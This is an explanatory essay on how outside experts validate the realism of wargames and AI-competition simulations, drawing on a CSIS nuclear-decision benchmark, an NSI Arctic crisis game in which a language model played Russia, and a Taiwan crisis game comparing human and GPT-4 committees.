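# Validating scenario realism in wargames and strategic simulations of AI competition

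## What does it mean for a strategic game's scenario to be realistic?

In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides in a conflict or contest and then face the consequences. Armed forces have used wargames for training and planning since the nineteenth century, and governments, think tanks and researchers now also use them to explore how states might compete over advanced AI. Every game begins with a scenario, which consists of the starting situation, actors, assumptions and scripted events that the designers give to the players. Officials may apply what they learn in a game to their work, so it matters whether the scenario resembles anything that could actually happen. Designers often ask outside reviewers, specialists who took no part in the design, to judge the scenario or the behaviour in it. A reviewer might be a retired admiral, a scholar of Chinese politics or an AI engineer,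 and each would check something different when judging whether the game is realistic.

### Types of game

Wargamers still argue about what counts as a wargame, and *Forging Wargamers* (Bae, 2022) describes the debates as heated. It cites Peter Perla's 2016 definition, which requires a representation of conflict or competition, people who make decisions in it, and consequences to which those people must respond. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a working guide and not official doctrine, uses almost the same definition and adds that the setting must be "safe-to-fail", so that players dare to try risky moves. The handbook also calls for friction that makes the decisions hard, such as an active opponent, scarce money or incomplete information.

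In a seminar game, teams play out the contest through discussion. Each team reads the scenario, debates what to do and announces a move. Someone then works out what follows from the moves, a step wargamers call adjudication. Usually an umpire who knows the subject does this by judgement, or the players agree on the likely result among themselves. *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes a US Army War College strategic game, which is close to this type, as a structured, facilitated interaction between experts. The structure distinguishes such a game from what wargamers call a BOPSAT, a "bunch of people sitting around talking".

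A rule-based game fixes the adjudication in advance. A table or formula gives the result of each player action, and the person in charge only has to know the rules. The board game Risk works this way, and so do many professional games. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants professional rules to have some analytic basis, since commercial designers aim for fun and fairness. A game model is the set of rules and assumptions a game uses to represent the world. A reviewer can read most of a rule-based game's model on paper, but much of a seminar game's model is in the umpire's head, and the reviewer learns it by watching the umpire make decisions.

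Researchers have also begun to run simulations in which a language model, an AI system that produces text, makes the decisions for every side or for one side against people. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game about an Arctic conflict, not an AI race, in which a language model played Russia and people represented NATO allies. NATO Allied Command Transformation calls an exercise computer- or simulation-assisted analysis, not a wargame, if an automated system makes the decisions. James Sterrett of the US Army's Command and General Staff College goes further in his foreword to Bae's volume, arguing that wargames become pointless without human players.

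Simulations that use language models change the reviewer's job. Researchers can run the same scenario hundreds of times, which would be impractical with a group of officials. But the adversary's behaviour now depends partly on the model's training, which a reviewer cannot read the way they can read its written instructions.

### Four parts of a game

In an invented game, two states, Aldia and Berun, are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The players learn from the briefing that Aldia's leading company is nine months ahead, that Berun buys most of its advanced chips abroad, and that Aldia's newest system can do much of the work of designing its own successor. Each turn represents three months. In the first turn, the Berun team orders its spies to steal the Aldian system's weights, the numbers that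 make up a trained AI model. The umpire rolls a die. On a five or a six, the theft succeeds and Berun's lag shrinks from nine months to three.

The starting situation is the easiest part to check, because much of it concerns the present. An analyst who follows chip shipments and data centres could judge whether a nine-month lead fits what the two states own. A specialist on Aldian politics could judge whether the government has any power over the company that holds the lead, a detail missing from the briefing.

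Whether the actors behave realistically is a separate question. Would Berun's leaders order the theft, or would they first offer a deal or threaten the chip supplier? Former officials, diplomats and scholars of the country are best qualified to judge this. They can also catch mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign actor reasons as one's own side would. Aldian officials who play Berun, for example, may simply do what Aldia would do in its place. A reviewer who reads the scenario document beforehand sees only the behaviour set by scripted events and role instructions, because the rest appears during play. Design choices that affect behaviour can also look merely procedural. In the Arctic game, NSI required the language model to produce one unified Russian decision instead of separate actions in each military domain. A Russia specialist might well object to treating Russia as a single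 decision-maker.

None of these people has special expertise in the technology. The briefing assumes that an AI system can do much of the work of designing its successor, and the theft rule assumes that Berun's engineers can run the stolen system on the chips they have. AI researchers and computer security engineers could judge those assumptions, as far as anyone can. If the first assumption is wrong, the race would be slower and the theft less urgent, even if the designers understood the politics of both states well.

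Adjudication requires several kinds of expertise. An officer with experience of cyber operations might have a view on the one-in-three chance of success, and an AI engineer on whether stolen weights are worth six months. A game designer or operations researcher also has to check how the rules work together. Suppose Berun suffers no penalty for a failed theft and the team may try again each turn. The chance of failing on all four turns in a year is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent, so Berun gets the weights within a year about 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who found the one-in-three figure reasonable may therefore have approved a game in which theft usually succeeds.

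Any of the four parts can be sound while another is badly wrong, so a regional specialist's approval of Berun's politics is not evidence that the die roll is sound.

### Validation and purpose

Validation means finding out how well a game model represents the real world for a stated purpose. In Instruction 5000.61, which took effect in September 2024 and replaced a 2009 version, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model or simulation, together with its data, represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Under this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and the user must specify the intended use: the class of problem, how the model will help with it, and what sort of output it will give. The instruction concerns models and simulations and does not mention wargames, but it counts any physical, mathematical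 or otherwise logical representation as a model, which is broad enough to include the rules of a game.

DoD separates validation from verification, which checks whether the model matches its developers' description. If success requires a five or a six under the rules of the Aldia–Berun game, but the software also counts a four, verification will catch the error. Validation examines whether a one-in-three chance of success was sensible. Accreditation comes afterwards, when an official certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

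The department also divides validation authority by subject. The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over how models represent foreign forces and capabilities, and each military department has final authority over how they represent its own forces. Validators compare the model with a referent, DoD's term for a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. Armies have codified a great deal about armoured brigades, but nobody has codified comparable knowledge about AGI. The instruction also gives no office final authority over how models represent technology that does not exist yet.

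How much this matters depends on the game's purpose. If the Aldia–Berun game is meant to teach new officials how a race affects decision-making, the nine-month lead can be wrong without much harm, provided that players face the dilemmas real officials would face. A research team using the game to look for options or dangers that nobody had listed needs a scenario with room for surprises, but the starting point can be unlikely.

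Testing a plan is more demanding. If Aldia's government wants to know whether its security measures would stop the theft, a game that decides the outcome with a fixed one-in-three chance can't help, because that chance is only the designers' guess. The players' reactions to a successful theft might still be worth studying. NATO Allied Command Transformation similarly says that wargames are not validation tools by themselves, though they can be a valuable part of a validation process.

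Forecasting is the most demanding use of a game, because the results would have to match what is likely, not only what is plausible (what could happen without contradicting what is known). NATO Allied Command Transformation advises against using wargames alone to predict probable outcomes, because a game's results depend on who plays and no two games with human players run alike. Both limits apply however well researched the scenario is.

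A reviewer therefore has to know the game's purpose before starting. At the US Army War College, the project team begins to define a game about 100 days before play. Markley offers a useful test of that definition, which is whether an outsider can grasp the game's precise intent in a single reading. DoD's minimum record of a validation includes who did the work and when, which version of the model they examined, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, and the limitations and assumptions they found. If a published game's only record of validation is that "experts reviewed the scenario", almost all of this is missing, and readers cannot tell what the experts approved or for which use.

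### Realistic without being real

The NATO research group SAS-139 held that wargames should be realistic without being real. By that standard, a game can have invented countries, such as Aldia and Berun, or three-month turns and still be realistic. It does need to reproduce the structure of a real choice: how far behind Berun is, what it can do about it, the downsides of each option, and how much its leaders know when they choose.

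Adding real-world detail to a scenario can make a game worse. NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook warns that a scenario needs enough information to engage the players, but that too much will overwhelm them or obscure the game's purpose. For example, a designer who lists every data centre in both countries may hide the decision the players are meant to face. Real names can also cause problems, because officials who play their own government may defend its current policy instead of trying another. The handbook notes that some officials refuse to make any decision in a game because they fear being judged.

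Departures from reality still need a reason. Three-month turns are a harmless simplification in a game about investment and export controls, but they seriously distort a crisis that leaders would have to settle over a weekend, because the players get no chance to misread each other from hour to hour.

### Face, content and predictive validity

A scenario has face validity if it looks reasonable to people who know the subject. The evidence is their opinion after reading the scenario or watching the game, which is easy to collect. Face validity also has practical value, because players who find the results unbelievable stop taking their decisions seriously. But a scenario can look right for poor reasons. Correct ministry names, a convincing map and a fluent intelligence briefing all make the Aldia–Berun game look more professional, but they don't help establish whether stolen weights are worth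 six months of progress.

A scenario has content validity if it includes the elements that matter for the question the game is meant to answer. To show this, someone has to list those elements, preferably before seeing the scenario, and then compare the list with the game. For a game about whether Berun would steal or negotiate, the list might include the chip supplier, Aldia's allies, the company's own interests and some way for either state to check a promise. The Aldia–Berun briefing gives the players no way to check a promise, so they have little reason to propose a deal, and analysts may mistake the result for evidence that states prefer theft. A reviewer who is asked only whether the scenario looks realistic can easily miss this gap, since everything in the briefing is reasonable. A game can also have content validity without looking realistic, as when a plain card game with coloured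 tokens seems childish to an admiral but contains every trade-off that matters.

Predictive validity is agreement between what a game produces and what later happens. Establishing it requires comparing game results recorded before the events with the events themselves, across enough cases to rule out luck. It can be hard to say what a game predicted. If five groups play the Aldia–Berun game, and Berun steals the weights in three and negotiates in two, it is unclear whether the game has predicted theft or a 60 per cent chance of theft, and one real outcome could not settle which. A game can also prevent the outcome it predicted, if a government dislikes the result and changes course. No race to AGI has yet run to its end, so there are no real outcomes to compare with games about one. Outside reviewers of these games can assess face validity and, if asked the right questions, content validity,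 but their opinions cannot establish predictive validity.

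## How is a scenario reviewed by outside experts?

Wargamers have not settled on a standard procedure for reviewing a scenario. In October 2017 a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, met to discuss what makes a wargame valid and useful. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) contains the group's conclusions and short papers by its members. One member, the game designer Merle Robinson, complained that the field lacked guidelines for due diligence. A thorough review still involves choosing the reviewers, showing them the scenario, asking them questions, recording their answers, settling disagreements, making changes and publishing an account of the work.

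### Reviewers, players, umpires and referees

When designers say that experts "contributed" to a game, the experts may have played it rather than reviewed the scenario. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on crisis games about AI and nuclear deterrence that CSIS ran in early 2023 with players who had ten or more years of national security experience. That experience is a good reason to study their decisions, but it doesn't validate the scenario, because players have to accept the scenario in order to play. *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, draws on a workshop on nuclear command systems whose organisers urged the expert participants not to "fight the scenario" and to suspend disbelief within reason. The request is fair,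 since a team that spends the morning disputing the premise never reaches the decisions. But disputing the premise is a reviewer's job, so the silence of players who followed that instruction shouldn't be counted as approval of the scenario.

Experts also serve as umpires. In the Aldia–Berun game, an officer with cyber operations experience might decide whether the theft of the weights succeeds. The officer could decide this well even if Berun's leaders had no reason to attempt a theft. An umpire who also reviews the game is partly reviewing their own judgement, so it is better to have someone else review it.

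Other experts read the final report, as referees do for an academic journal. CSIS (2025), a collection of research papers rather than a wargame report, thanks senior experts who reviewed and edited the chapters. Referees of a wargame report can object to a conclusion that the play doesn't support. They can also object to the scenario, but by then the game is over and the scenario can't be changed.

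### Choosing the reviewers

A game like Aldia–Berun needs several kinds of specialist, and they are hard to get. Downes-Martin and colleagues list this scarcity among the main barriers to good wargames, along with day jobs that leave people little time before the game. It is easier to ask the designers' own colleagues, but they probably have the same training as the designers and have heard the same arguments.

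Some teams review their own scenarios. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios that one team of postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students had both created and reviewed. A colleague can catch contradictions and unclear wording, but is less likely to question an assumption that everyone on the team holds.

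A reviewer can be independent of the designers and still depend on the sponsor, the organisation that commissions the game and usually pays for it. For example, an officer may hesitate to criticise a scenario that makes a new weapon look essential if his own service is buying the weapon. People with technical knowledge often have a stake too. An engineer at Aldia's leading company would know more than anyone about the nine-month lead, but might exaggerate it to attract investment or play it down to avoid regulation. Downes-Martin and colleagues note that the owners of new technologies are sometimes unwilling to commit to specific effects. Designers can't simply exclude such people, who may be the only ones with the information, but they can treat them as sources, ask someone without a stake to judge the scenario, and publish the affiliations of both.

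### What reviewers see and what they answer

A reviewer needs the scenario in the form the players will get, together with the role instructions, the adjudication rules and a list of the designers' assumptions. The designers should also identify any deliberate departures from reality. Jensen and colleagues' foreign-policy benchmark combined states in ways that contradict present alliances, to see whether the language models' answers reflected current politics. A regional specialist who did not know this would report the combinations as mistakes.

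Secrecy can prevent reviewers from seeing everything. Sometimes this is unavoidable, but Downes-Martin and colleagues list using classification to restrict critical information as one way to rig a game. If reviewers saw only an unclassified summary, their approval applies only to that summary.

Reviewers can use criteria from scenario planners, who write alternative futures for companies and governments. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper that treats scenario-writing as a planning problem for software, lists four common criteria for a single scenario: plausibility, internal consistency, relevance and challenge. Relevance depends on the concerns of the organisation that will use the scenario, so an outsider may need help to judge it. A fifth criterion applies to a set of scenarios, which should differ in structure rather than merely vary one base case.

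The word "plausible" causes the most confusion. *Polyscene* calls a scenario plausible if it can happen, but many people take the word to mean fairly likely. Even the 2017 working group used it in more than one way. Its members agreed that a wargame should have a plausible scenario, yet Roger Meade, who then led wargaming at US Pacific Command, wrote that a game's assumptions need not be realistic or even plausible, only possible. A reviewer asked only "Is this plausible?" may therefore reject a scenario for being unlikely when the designers wanted an unlikely one. It is clearer to ask two separate questions: whether anything in the scenario contradicts what the reviewer knows, and how likely the scenario is.

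Reviewers should also say what a scenario leaves out. Half of the 2017 group worked out how someone would design a wargame to deceive a decision maker, and several of their methods rely on omission. One example is a missile-targeting game that leaves out cyber operations and electronic warfare.

### Recording answers and settling disagreements

Reviewers' answers are most informative if each person writes them down before hearing the others, gives reasons, and can answer "outside my expertise". Without that option, a China scholar's silence about chip manufacturing may look like agreement. Separate answers for each assumption are also more useful than a verdict on the whole scenario, because the designers can see what to fix.

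Suppose one specialist on Berun expects its leaders to order the theft, while another expects them to offer a deal first. The designers could leave the choice to the players, or run the game once on each assumption and compare the results, but averaging the two opinions would be meaningless. For questionable assumptions, Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend running the game both ways, which analysts call sensitivity analysis. If there is only time for one version, the designers have to choose, and the account of the review should include the argument they rejected, just as Gary Schnurrpusch, a retired US Navy captain in the group, wanted game reports to include dissenting views from play.

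John Hanley, another member, argued that specialists reach a more objective judgement when they can question the points they agree and disagree on. By "objective" he meant that different observers see the same thing. Agreement is weaker evidence if the observers all learned about Berun from the same few books.

Designers usually change the scenario after the review, and approval of the old version doesn't automatically cover the new one. If they raise the chance of theft to make the game livelier, the cyber specialist needs to review it again. Robinson estimated that checklists and peer review would add about 20 per cent to the time and cost of developing a game, though this was his personal view and not a measurement.

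Readers learn very little about the review if the published report only thanks the reviewers. It would be more useful to report, for example, that six named reviewers commented on the third draft and asked for eleven changes, that the designers made nine of them, and that one reviewer still considers the nine-month lead far too long.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

One review with several published steps comes from research on nuclear policy, not from a game about an AI race. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the AI evaluation company Scale AI, studied how eight language models advise states on nuclear decisions. The benchmark is a fixed set of 151 test questions, each a short scenario ending in a choice between listed options. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have halved a state's nuclear arsenal, and the language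 model must recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to a nuclear first strike. The benchmark has no players or umpire, so reviewers had only the scenario and its options to judge.

Two of the authors, both with doctorates in international relations, wrote the scenarios. They worked from shared guidelines and drafted practice scenarios together to check that they applied the guidelines the same way. They took situations from published scholarship and two datasets of past crises and disputes, then removed the details that tied each one to a particular case. Each writer reviewed the other's scenarios, and a third reviewer checked them all. The reviewers looked for internal coherence, practical plausibility and clear separation between the options, and the team revised or discarded drafts that did not pose an appropriate decision. Specialists in AI evaluation looked for wording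 that could push a language model towards one answer. Military officers on fellowships at a national-security research institution then reviewed a subset of the scenarios and judged every one in it valid.

The early steps are sensible for producing consistent scenarios, but they are mostly internal. The two writers reviewed each other's work under the same guidelines, and the paper does not say whether the third reviewer came from outside the project. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the writers' institutional and national perspective may have shaped the benchmark's coverage despite the review. They do not report how many drafts the reviewers rejected, which would have shown how strict the process was.

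The officers look most like outside reviewers, but their verdict is the hardest part to interpret. Jensen and colleagues don't say, in the main text or the fifteen appendices, how large the subset was, how they chose it, how many officers there were or what question the officers answered. "Valid" might have meant that the situation could happen, that an officer would recognise the decision, or that the options were complete. Jensen and colleagues also don't name the officers' institution. CSIS is itself a national-security research institution, so readers can't tell whether the officers were colleagues of some of the authors.

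It is also unclear which version the officers saw. The writers called the states "Actor A" and "Actor B", and the team later filled in real countries and added sentences that raised the pressure, which turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. As the authors describe it, the expert review came before this step. An officer could easily accept that conventional strikes might halve an unnamed state's arsenal. The same officer might well object to a finished prompt in which China has done this to the United States, because the United States keeps part of its arsenal on submarines at sea.

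Another check in the study suggests that a scenario judged "valid" can still omit a realistic option. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the prompts on the language models with "None of the above" as an extra option. In arms control, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models chose the new option in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Governments often negotiate over conditions, so the original options left out an important choice. The evidence is limited because the 24 responses came from only three scenarios, and the officers may not have seen any of them.

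The team reported this check in much more detail than the officers' review. The language models proposed 40 alternatives across the four subjects, and the two writers classified them independently, without knowing which model had produced each one. The writers agreed on the closest listed option for 75 per cent of the alternatives, but they agreed on whether the alternative followed from the model's own reasoning for only 42.5 per cent, which was no better than chance. The team did not report comparable figures for the officers, which would have shown whether they reached their verdict separately and whether any had doubts.

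A proofreader is more likely than an officer to catch some errors. In the appendix's example on stopping another state's nuclear programme, the option labelled "no intervention" is to conduct a military operation, and the one labelled "high intervention" is to take no action. The labels look swapped. The mistake may be only in the appendix, and the released data should settle that. In DoD's terms, this is a question for verification, since the officers could have found the scenario entirely realistic and still missed the error.

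### What does unanimous approval imply?

A score of 100 per cent sounds decisive, but its weight depends on how many scenarios the officers read. Suppose the officers would reject a share *p* of all the scenarios if they read every one. The chance that *n* randomly drawn scenarios all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result became a one-in-twenty event. To find out, set the chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

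*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With a subset of 20, a number chosen only for illustration, the officers could approve every scenario they review even if they would reject about 14 per cent of the whole set, or about 21 of the 151 scenarios. (A more exact calculation, which accounts for drawing each scenario only once, gives 19.) The 14 per cent bound rises to about 45 per cent with a subset of five and falls to about 6 per cent with a subset of fifty.

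The calculation is valid only if the scenarios were drawn at random. If the authors picked scenarios they thought were the most polished or would interest the officers, the result gives no bound on the rest.

Even if the subset is drawn at random, the result only puts an upper limit on the share of all the scenarios that these particular officers would reject. It does not show whether they would reject a bad scenario, since a panel that approved everything would also score 100 per cent, on a subset of any size. The designers could test for this by mixing in a few scenarios with deliberate flaws, such as one in which a landlocked state blockades a port with its navy. If the reviewers approved those too, their approval of the others would be very weak evidence of realism.

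Poor reporting of uncertainty extends beyond this benchmark. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, most of the reviewed wargames that claim to work like scientific experiments did not adequately quantify statistical significance or account for errors and biases.

### An independent board and the sponsor's preconceptions

The 2017 working group's main proposal for review was an independent peer review board, which would examine the game's objectives, assumptions, scenario, data, design, play, adjudication and analysis. The group wanted the board to be "empowered" and suggested, among other things, that it be able to approve or reject assumptions. Outside reviewers usually have much less power, because designers are free to ignore their comments. The group expected some people to resist its safeguards as onerous and costly, and replied that the cost has to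 be weighed against the game's importance to national security. It based its advice on structured discussion among experienced wargamers, not on a comparison of games with and without a board. The advice also leaves open who should appoint the board. If the sponsor appoints the board and can dismiss it, the board may be independent of the designers but still depend on the sponsor, who has the most to lose from an unwelcome result.

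The group also advised designers to keep the game's design and play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions. This seems to contradict the first proposal, but the aim was to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information conflicts with what they believe. Sponsors who find a game absurd are likely to dismiss its results, however good the analysis. A game that starts from familiar assumptions is more likely to change their minds. The group added that the preconceptions must not drive the objectives, design, play, analysis or reporting. Meade called this a delicate balancing act, since designers have to win the sponsor's support without pandering.

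Designers probably cannot fully satisfy both halves of the advice, because a design that fits the sponsor's beliefs as closely as possible has to some extent followed from them. Expert reviewers may then judge the scenario valid because it is familiar. Suppose Aldia's security minister commissions the game and is convinced that Berun always steals and never bargains. To avoid an argument, the designers leave out any way to negotiate. The minister finds the scenario realistic, as do three reviewers from the ministry who have worked for years on the same assumption. The Berun team steals the weights, and the minister takes this as confirmation. Everyone involved may have been honest, but the reviewers' approval shows only that the scenario matches what the ministry already believed.

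Members of the group disagreed on whether the sponsor's opinion counts towards validity. Gil Cardona, who ran wargaming at US European Command, called the sponsor "the key vote in terms of validity". Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired the group, treated the sponsor's acceptance as part of a game's usefulness instead. Downes-Martin's approach is safer for anyone organising a review, because reviewers can still find a game invalid after its sponsor has accepted it.

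Designers who follow the advice can reduce the risk by listing the sponsor's beliefs that they built into the scenario and asking reviewers about each one. At least some reviewers should come from outside the sponsor's organisation and be known to disagree with it. In the minister's case, a former diplomat who had negotiated with Berun could say whether its leaders ever bargain. The designers could then run a second version in which Berun can offer a deal and see whether the players still choose theft.

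## What do military and regional specialists find that designers miss?

The officers who reviewed the nuclear benchmark approved every scenario they saw, so their review shows little about what specialists can catch. NSI's Arctic crisis game from November 2025 is more informative because its reviewers found many faults, which NSI published. Their complaints would also apply to a game like Aldia–Berun, although the Arctic game was not about an AI race.

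### The Arctic game

The game begins with a Russian drilling platform anchored near Svalbard, a Norwegian Arctic archipelago. The platform is inside Norway's exclusive economic zone, where Norway controls the resources, and Russia's Northern Fleet is escorting it. NATO must decide whether the platform is a commercial venture, civilian infrastructure or a military encroachment. Both sides receive deliberately incomplete information.

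Fifteen senior military representatives from twelve NATO states, including defence attachés (officers posted to their countries' embassies), played the alliance. A language model with no special training, which NSI's report calls "ChatGPT 4.0", played Russia.

Both sides made an opening move at the same time and then responded to each other, while a gamemaster added new events and intelligence. In each turn, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed, the alliance took no action, though individual states still could. The real NATO needs all its members to agree, so majority voting made joint action easier than it would be in a crisis. NSI also describes the timescale inconsistently. The main text gives about 24 hours for all five turns, while an appendix gives about 24 hours for each. The difference affects realism because governments can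 consult lawyers and allies far more thoroughly in five days than in one.

The designers controlled the language model through a written prompt with a simple scoring system. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the greatest weight for the Putin regime, and required the model to consider strategic priorities, institutional influences and the risk of escalation before making a decision. Some weights changed during play. If NATO used force, for example, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1. With each decision, the model had to give a rationale of two or three sentences and a one-line summary of each institution's position.

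The scoring system also penalised escalation. The penalty was the average of three risks:

penalty = (NATO retaliation + Chinese disapproval + domestic instability) / 3

Averaging risk scores can hide a severe risk. Suppose a move's penalty is the average of three risks, each scored from 0 to 10. A move that scores 9 for NATO retaliation and 0 for the other two gets a penalty of 3, and so does a move that scores 3 on all three. A Russian general would probably not see those moves as equally dangerous. An operations researcher could have raised this before play, but NSI reports only an assessment made afterwards.

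The NATO players took part in that assessment, along with four Russia specialists who had not played: Glenn Corn, Mark Katz, Scott Cullinane and Eric Shiraev. They considered whether the model's actions were operationally plausible, whether they fitted Russian strategic culture (a state's habits of thought about power and war), and whether the escalation was believable. The specialists worked independently and gave written feedback. NSI combined both groups' comments into one set of findings and rarely identifies who made which point.

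### Errors of fact

In the first turn, the language model had Russia offer Poland preferential terms for liquefied natural gas. Anyone who follows European energy trade would know that Russia does not export liquefied gas to Poland, but NSI does not name the person who noticed. NSI credits the Latvian attaché with pointing out during play that the 1974 SOLAS convention, a treaty on safety at sea, does not provide for a "Scientific Safety Zone". The model had cited the convention as the legal basis for one. A maritime lawyer or a naval officer would be well placed to catch this error.

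Errors like these are the easiest to settle because a reviewer can look up the answer, but a generalist can still easily miss them. The gamemaster checked the model's decisions for obvious errors and factual impossibilities and missed both mistakes.

The realism of the safety zone is also hard to judge. NSI lists the inaccurate citation among the model's weaknesses but lists a fabricated legal framework, apparently the same move, among its successes. The NATO players had to debate how to answer a claim that had no legal basis but sounded credible. States sometimes make false legal claims, so the error alone does not make the move unrealistic. A lawyer can establish that the claim is false, but it takes a specialist in Russian diplomacy to judge whether Moscow would make a claim about a treaty that an opponent could immediately refute.

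### Missing institutions and missing friction

The prompt gave weights to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, and its foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It left out the GRU, the military intelligence agency, which plays a large part in cyber operations, disinformation and covert action. NSI thinks the omission may have led the model to underuse the aggressive, deniable operations the GRU is known for. This is a failure of content validity, and a former intelligence officer or a scholar of Russia's security services could have found it by reading the prompt alone.

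Reviewers also missed the practical obstacles that real governments face. In the game, Norway tried to board and inspect the platform. The model responded with armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, a protest at the UN Security Council, an immediate ban on Arctic crude oil exports, staged media footage and covert underwater operations. Each action is possible, but a real state would struggle to coordinate all of them at once. The specialists pointed to supply bottlenecks, failed communications, corruption that leaves units unready, and subordinates who distort information as they pass it up.

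Officers who have planned operations are the most likely to notice when a scenario leaves out practical limits. They would ask where the coast guard vessels were when the order came and how long they needed to reach the platform. A regional specialist would know more about how officials in Moscow hide bad news from their superiors. The designers had assumed that the model would supply such limits from its general knowledge, but NSI concluded that this was not enough. Its suggestions for the next version include named leaders with biographies, explicit points of friction and real constraints on resources.

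A game about an AI race could easily have the same fault. If the rules cut Berun's lag to three months as soon as it steals the weights, they leave no time for its engineers to get the system running or for its ministries to fight over who controls it.

### A Russia that was too orderly

Both attachés and outside specialists found the simulated Russia highly rational and methodical. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, privately approached another head of state, or reacted disproportionately. One specialist said the model was more consistently logical and measured than the Kremlin is. Another compared Russian escalation to a repeated game of chicken, in which each side bets that the other will swerve first. Specialists also said Russia's leaders may care more about avoiding humiliation than about material losses, and often see hostility even in well-meant Western actions.

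The prompt described decisions by a coordinated apparatus under Putin, but not his tolerance for risk or his personal style. A military planner might easily accept this orderly description, since staff officers learn to plan in orderly steps. Former diplomats, intelligence officers and scholars who have followed the same leaders for years are better placed to notice what is missing.

NSI suggests that the model was cautious because the escalation penalty encouraged caution and because language models trained on a broad range of text tend to produce reasonable, consensus-style answers. The game cannot show which cause mattered more, because the institute tried only one model with one prompt. A single game also can't show how the model usually behaves. Even if the model made a nuclear threat in one game out of five, a single game would have an 80 per cent chance of showing none. The reviewers'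 criticism therefore applies only to how the model played Russia in this game, and a few dozen repeat runs might have produced a less cautious Russia.

Reviewers also found that the model's actions did not always serve a clear goal. While playing Russia, it proposed an Arctic environmental conference hosted by the UN. Russia could make such a proposal, but it had no visible connection to Russia's goals in the game. The proposal would pass a checklist of plausible actions, so to catch the problem, someone has to follow the moves from turn to turn and ask what Russia is trying to gain.

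### What the reviewers accepted and where they disagreed

The reviewers accepted much of the model's behaviour as realistic. They recognised its preference for ambiguity and deniability from real Russian conduct, and the attachés thought the model created the kind of uncertainty that Russia creates in disputes short of war. For example, it used underwater drones to map weaknesses in undersea cables and described warship movements as protection for civilian research. Its response to one NATO action split the players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

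A human Red team, the players who act as the adversary, did something similar in another Svalbard game, described in Small Wars Journal. Playing Russia, the team put pressure on NATO's Nordic and Baltic members, hoping to divide the alliance without starting a war. The similarity only modestly supports the Arctic game's realism, because the other game was set up to study hybrid actions, which mix military and non-military pressure short of open war. Both Red teams may also have drawn on the same Western writing about Russia.

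NSI writes that the reviewers had "widely different concerns" on other points, but its report does not set out the competing views. Some of the published findings are hard to reconcile. The report describes the model's decisions as reflecting long-term strategic objectives, but elsewhere says the model seems to lack a clear goal. It also says the model shifts pressure in response to NATO's actions, yet participants thought it escalated whatever NATO did. These views may have come from different reviewers, or the reviewers may have had different turns in mind, but readers can't tell because the report merges the comments.

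Participants thought the game less realistic because the model did not explain its decisions well enough for them to interpret Russian intent. That complaint is open to question, because real adversaries seldom explain themselves and officials have to infer intent from intelligence, past behaviour and private contacts. The game could give players more of that evidence without showing them Russia's reasoning. Reviewers, however, need a fuller explanation, including the options the model rejected, and NSI recommends asking for one. They should treat it with some caution, because a language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision.

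The way the assessment was done limits how far these findings can be trusted. NSI published no ratings, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers thought the simulated Russia was nearly right or only good enough for a class exercise. Four outside specialists are too few to represent the range of opinion on Russia. The attachés were judging a game they had just played, and after a day under pressure they may have mistaken a difficult opponent for a realistic one. Five of the twelve states (Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Poland) border Russia, so their officers have good reason to study it closely but may also share a view of it. The language model was old by the time of the game, and a newer one might make different mistakes.

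The game had neither Russian players nor allied officials experienced in playing Russians, so the experts' opinions also stood in for them. NSI acknowledges this and calls validating the accuracy of the model's behaviour "inherently difficult". If the specialists misunderstand how Putin makes decisions, a model that perfectly matched their description would be wrong in the same way.

### When Americans play China

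The institute had faced a related problem in an earlier game. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game from December 2023 that compared human decisions with those of OpenAI's GPT-4. Nine people played a committee of senior US officials, and GPT-4 played an identical committee on its own. Americans on the institute's staff played China against both.

The scenario, adapted from one by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, is set in 2026. An American destroyer breaks down near Taiwan, and a Chinese coast guard vessel fires on a helicopter sent to help it. Jaffer and Jones call the growing tension behind the crisis highly realistic, because Chinese military aircraft had already entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone many times. That is a good argument that the starting situation is realistic, but it does not show that China's later decisions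 in the game were.

Those decisions largely determined the result. The human committee threatened force, prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait and imposed heavy sanctions, including on Xi Jinping, and the China team backed down. GPT-4 favoured diplomacy and defensive measures. The China team responded to its committee by seizing Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland, to prepare to invade Taiwan. In debriefs, the China team explained that it had found the human committee more willing to fight.

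Jaffer and Jones warn twice that mirror-imaging may have affected the result. An American player who believes that firmness deters China may, when playing China, back down if the other side is firm, and the game then seems to confirm that belief. The China team was also not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so it may have known things about the committee that Beijing would not. They list other limits, including the lack of a robust control and the absence of allies from the scenario.

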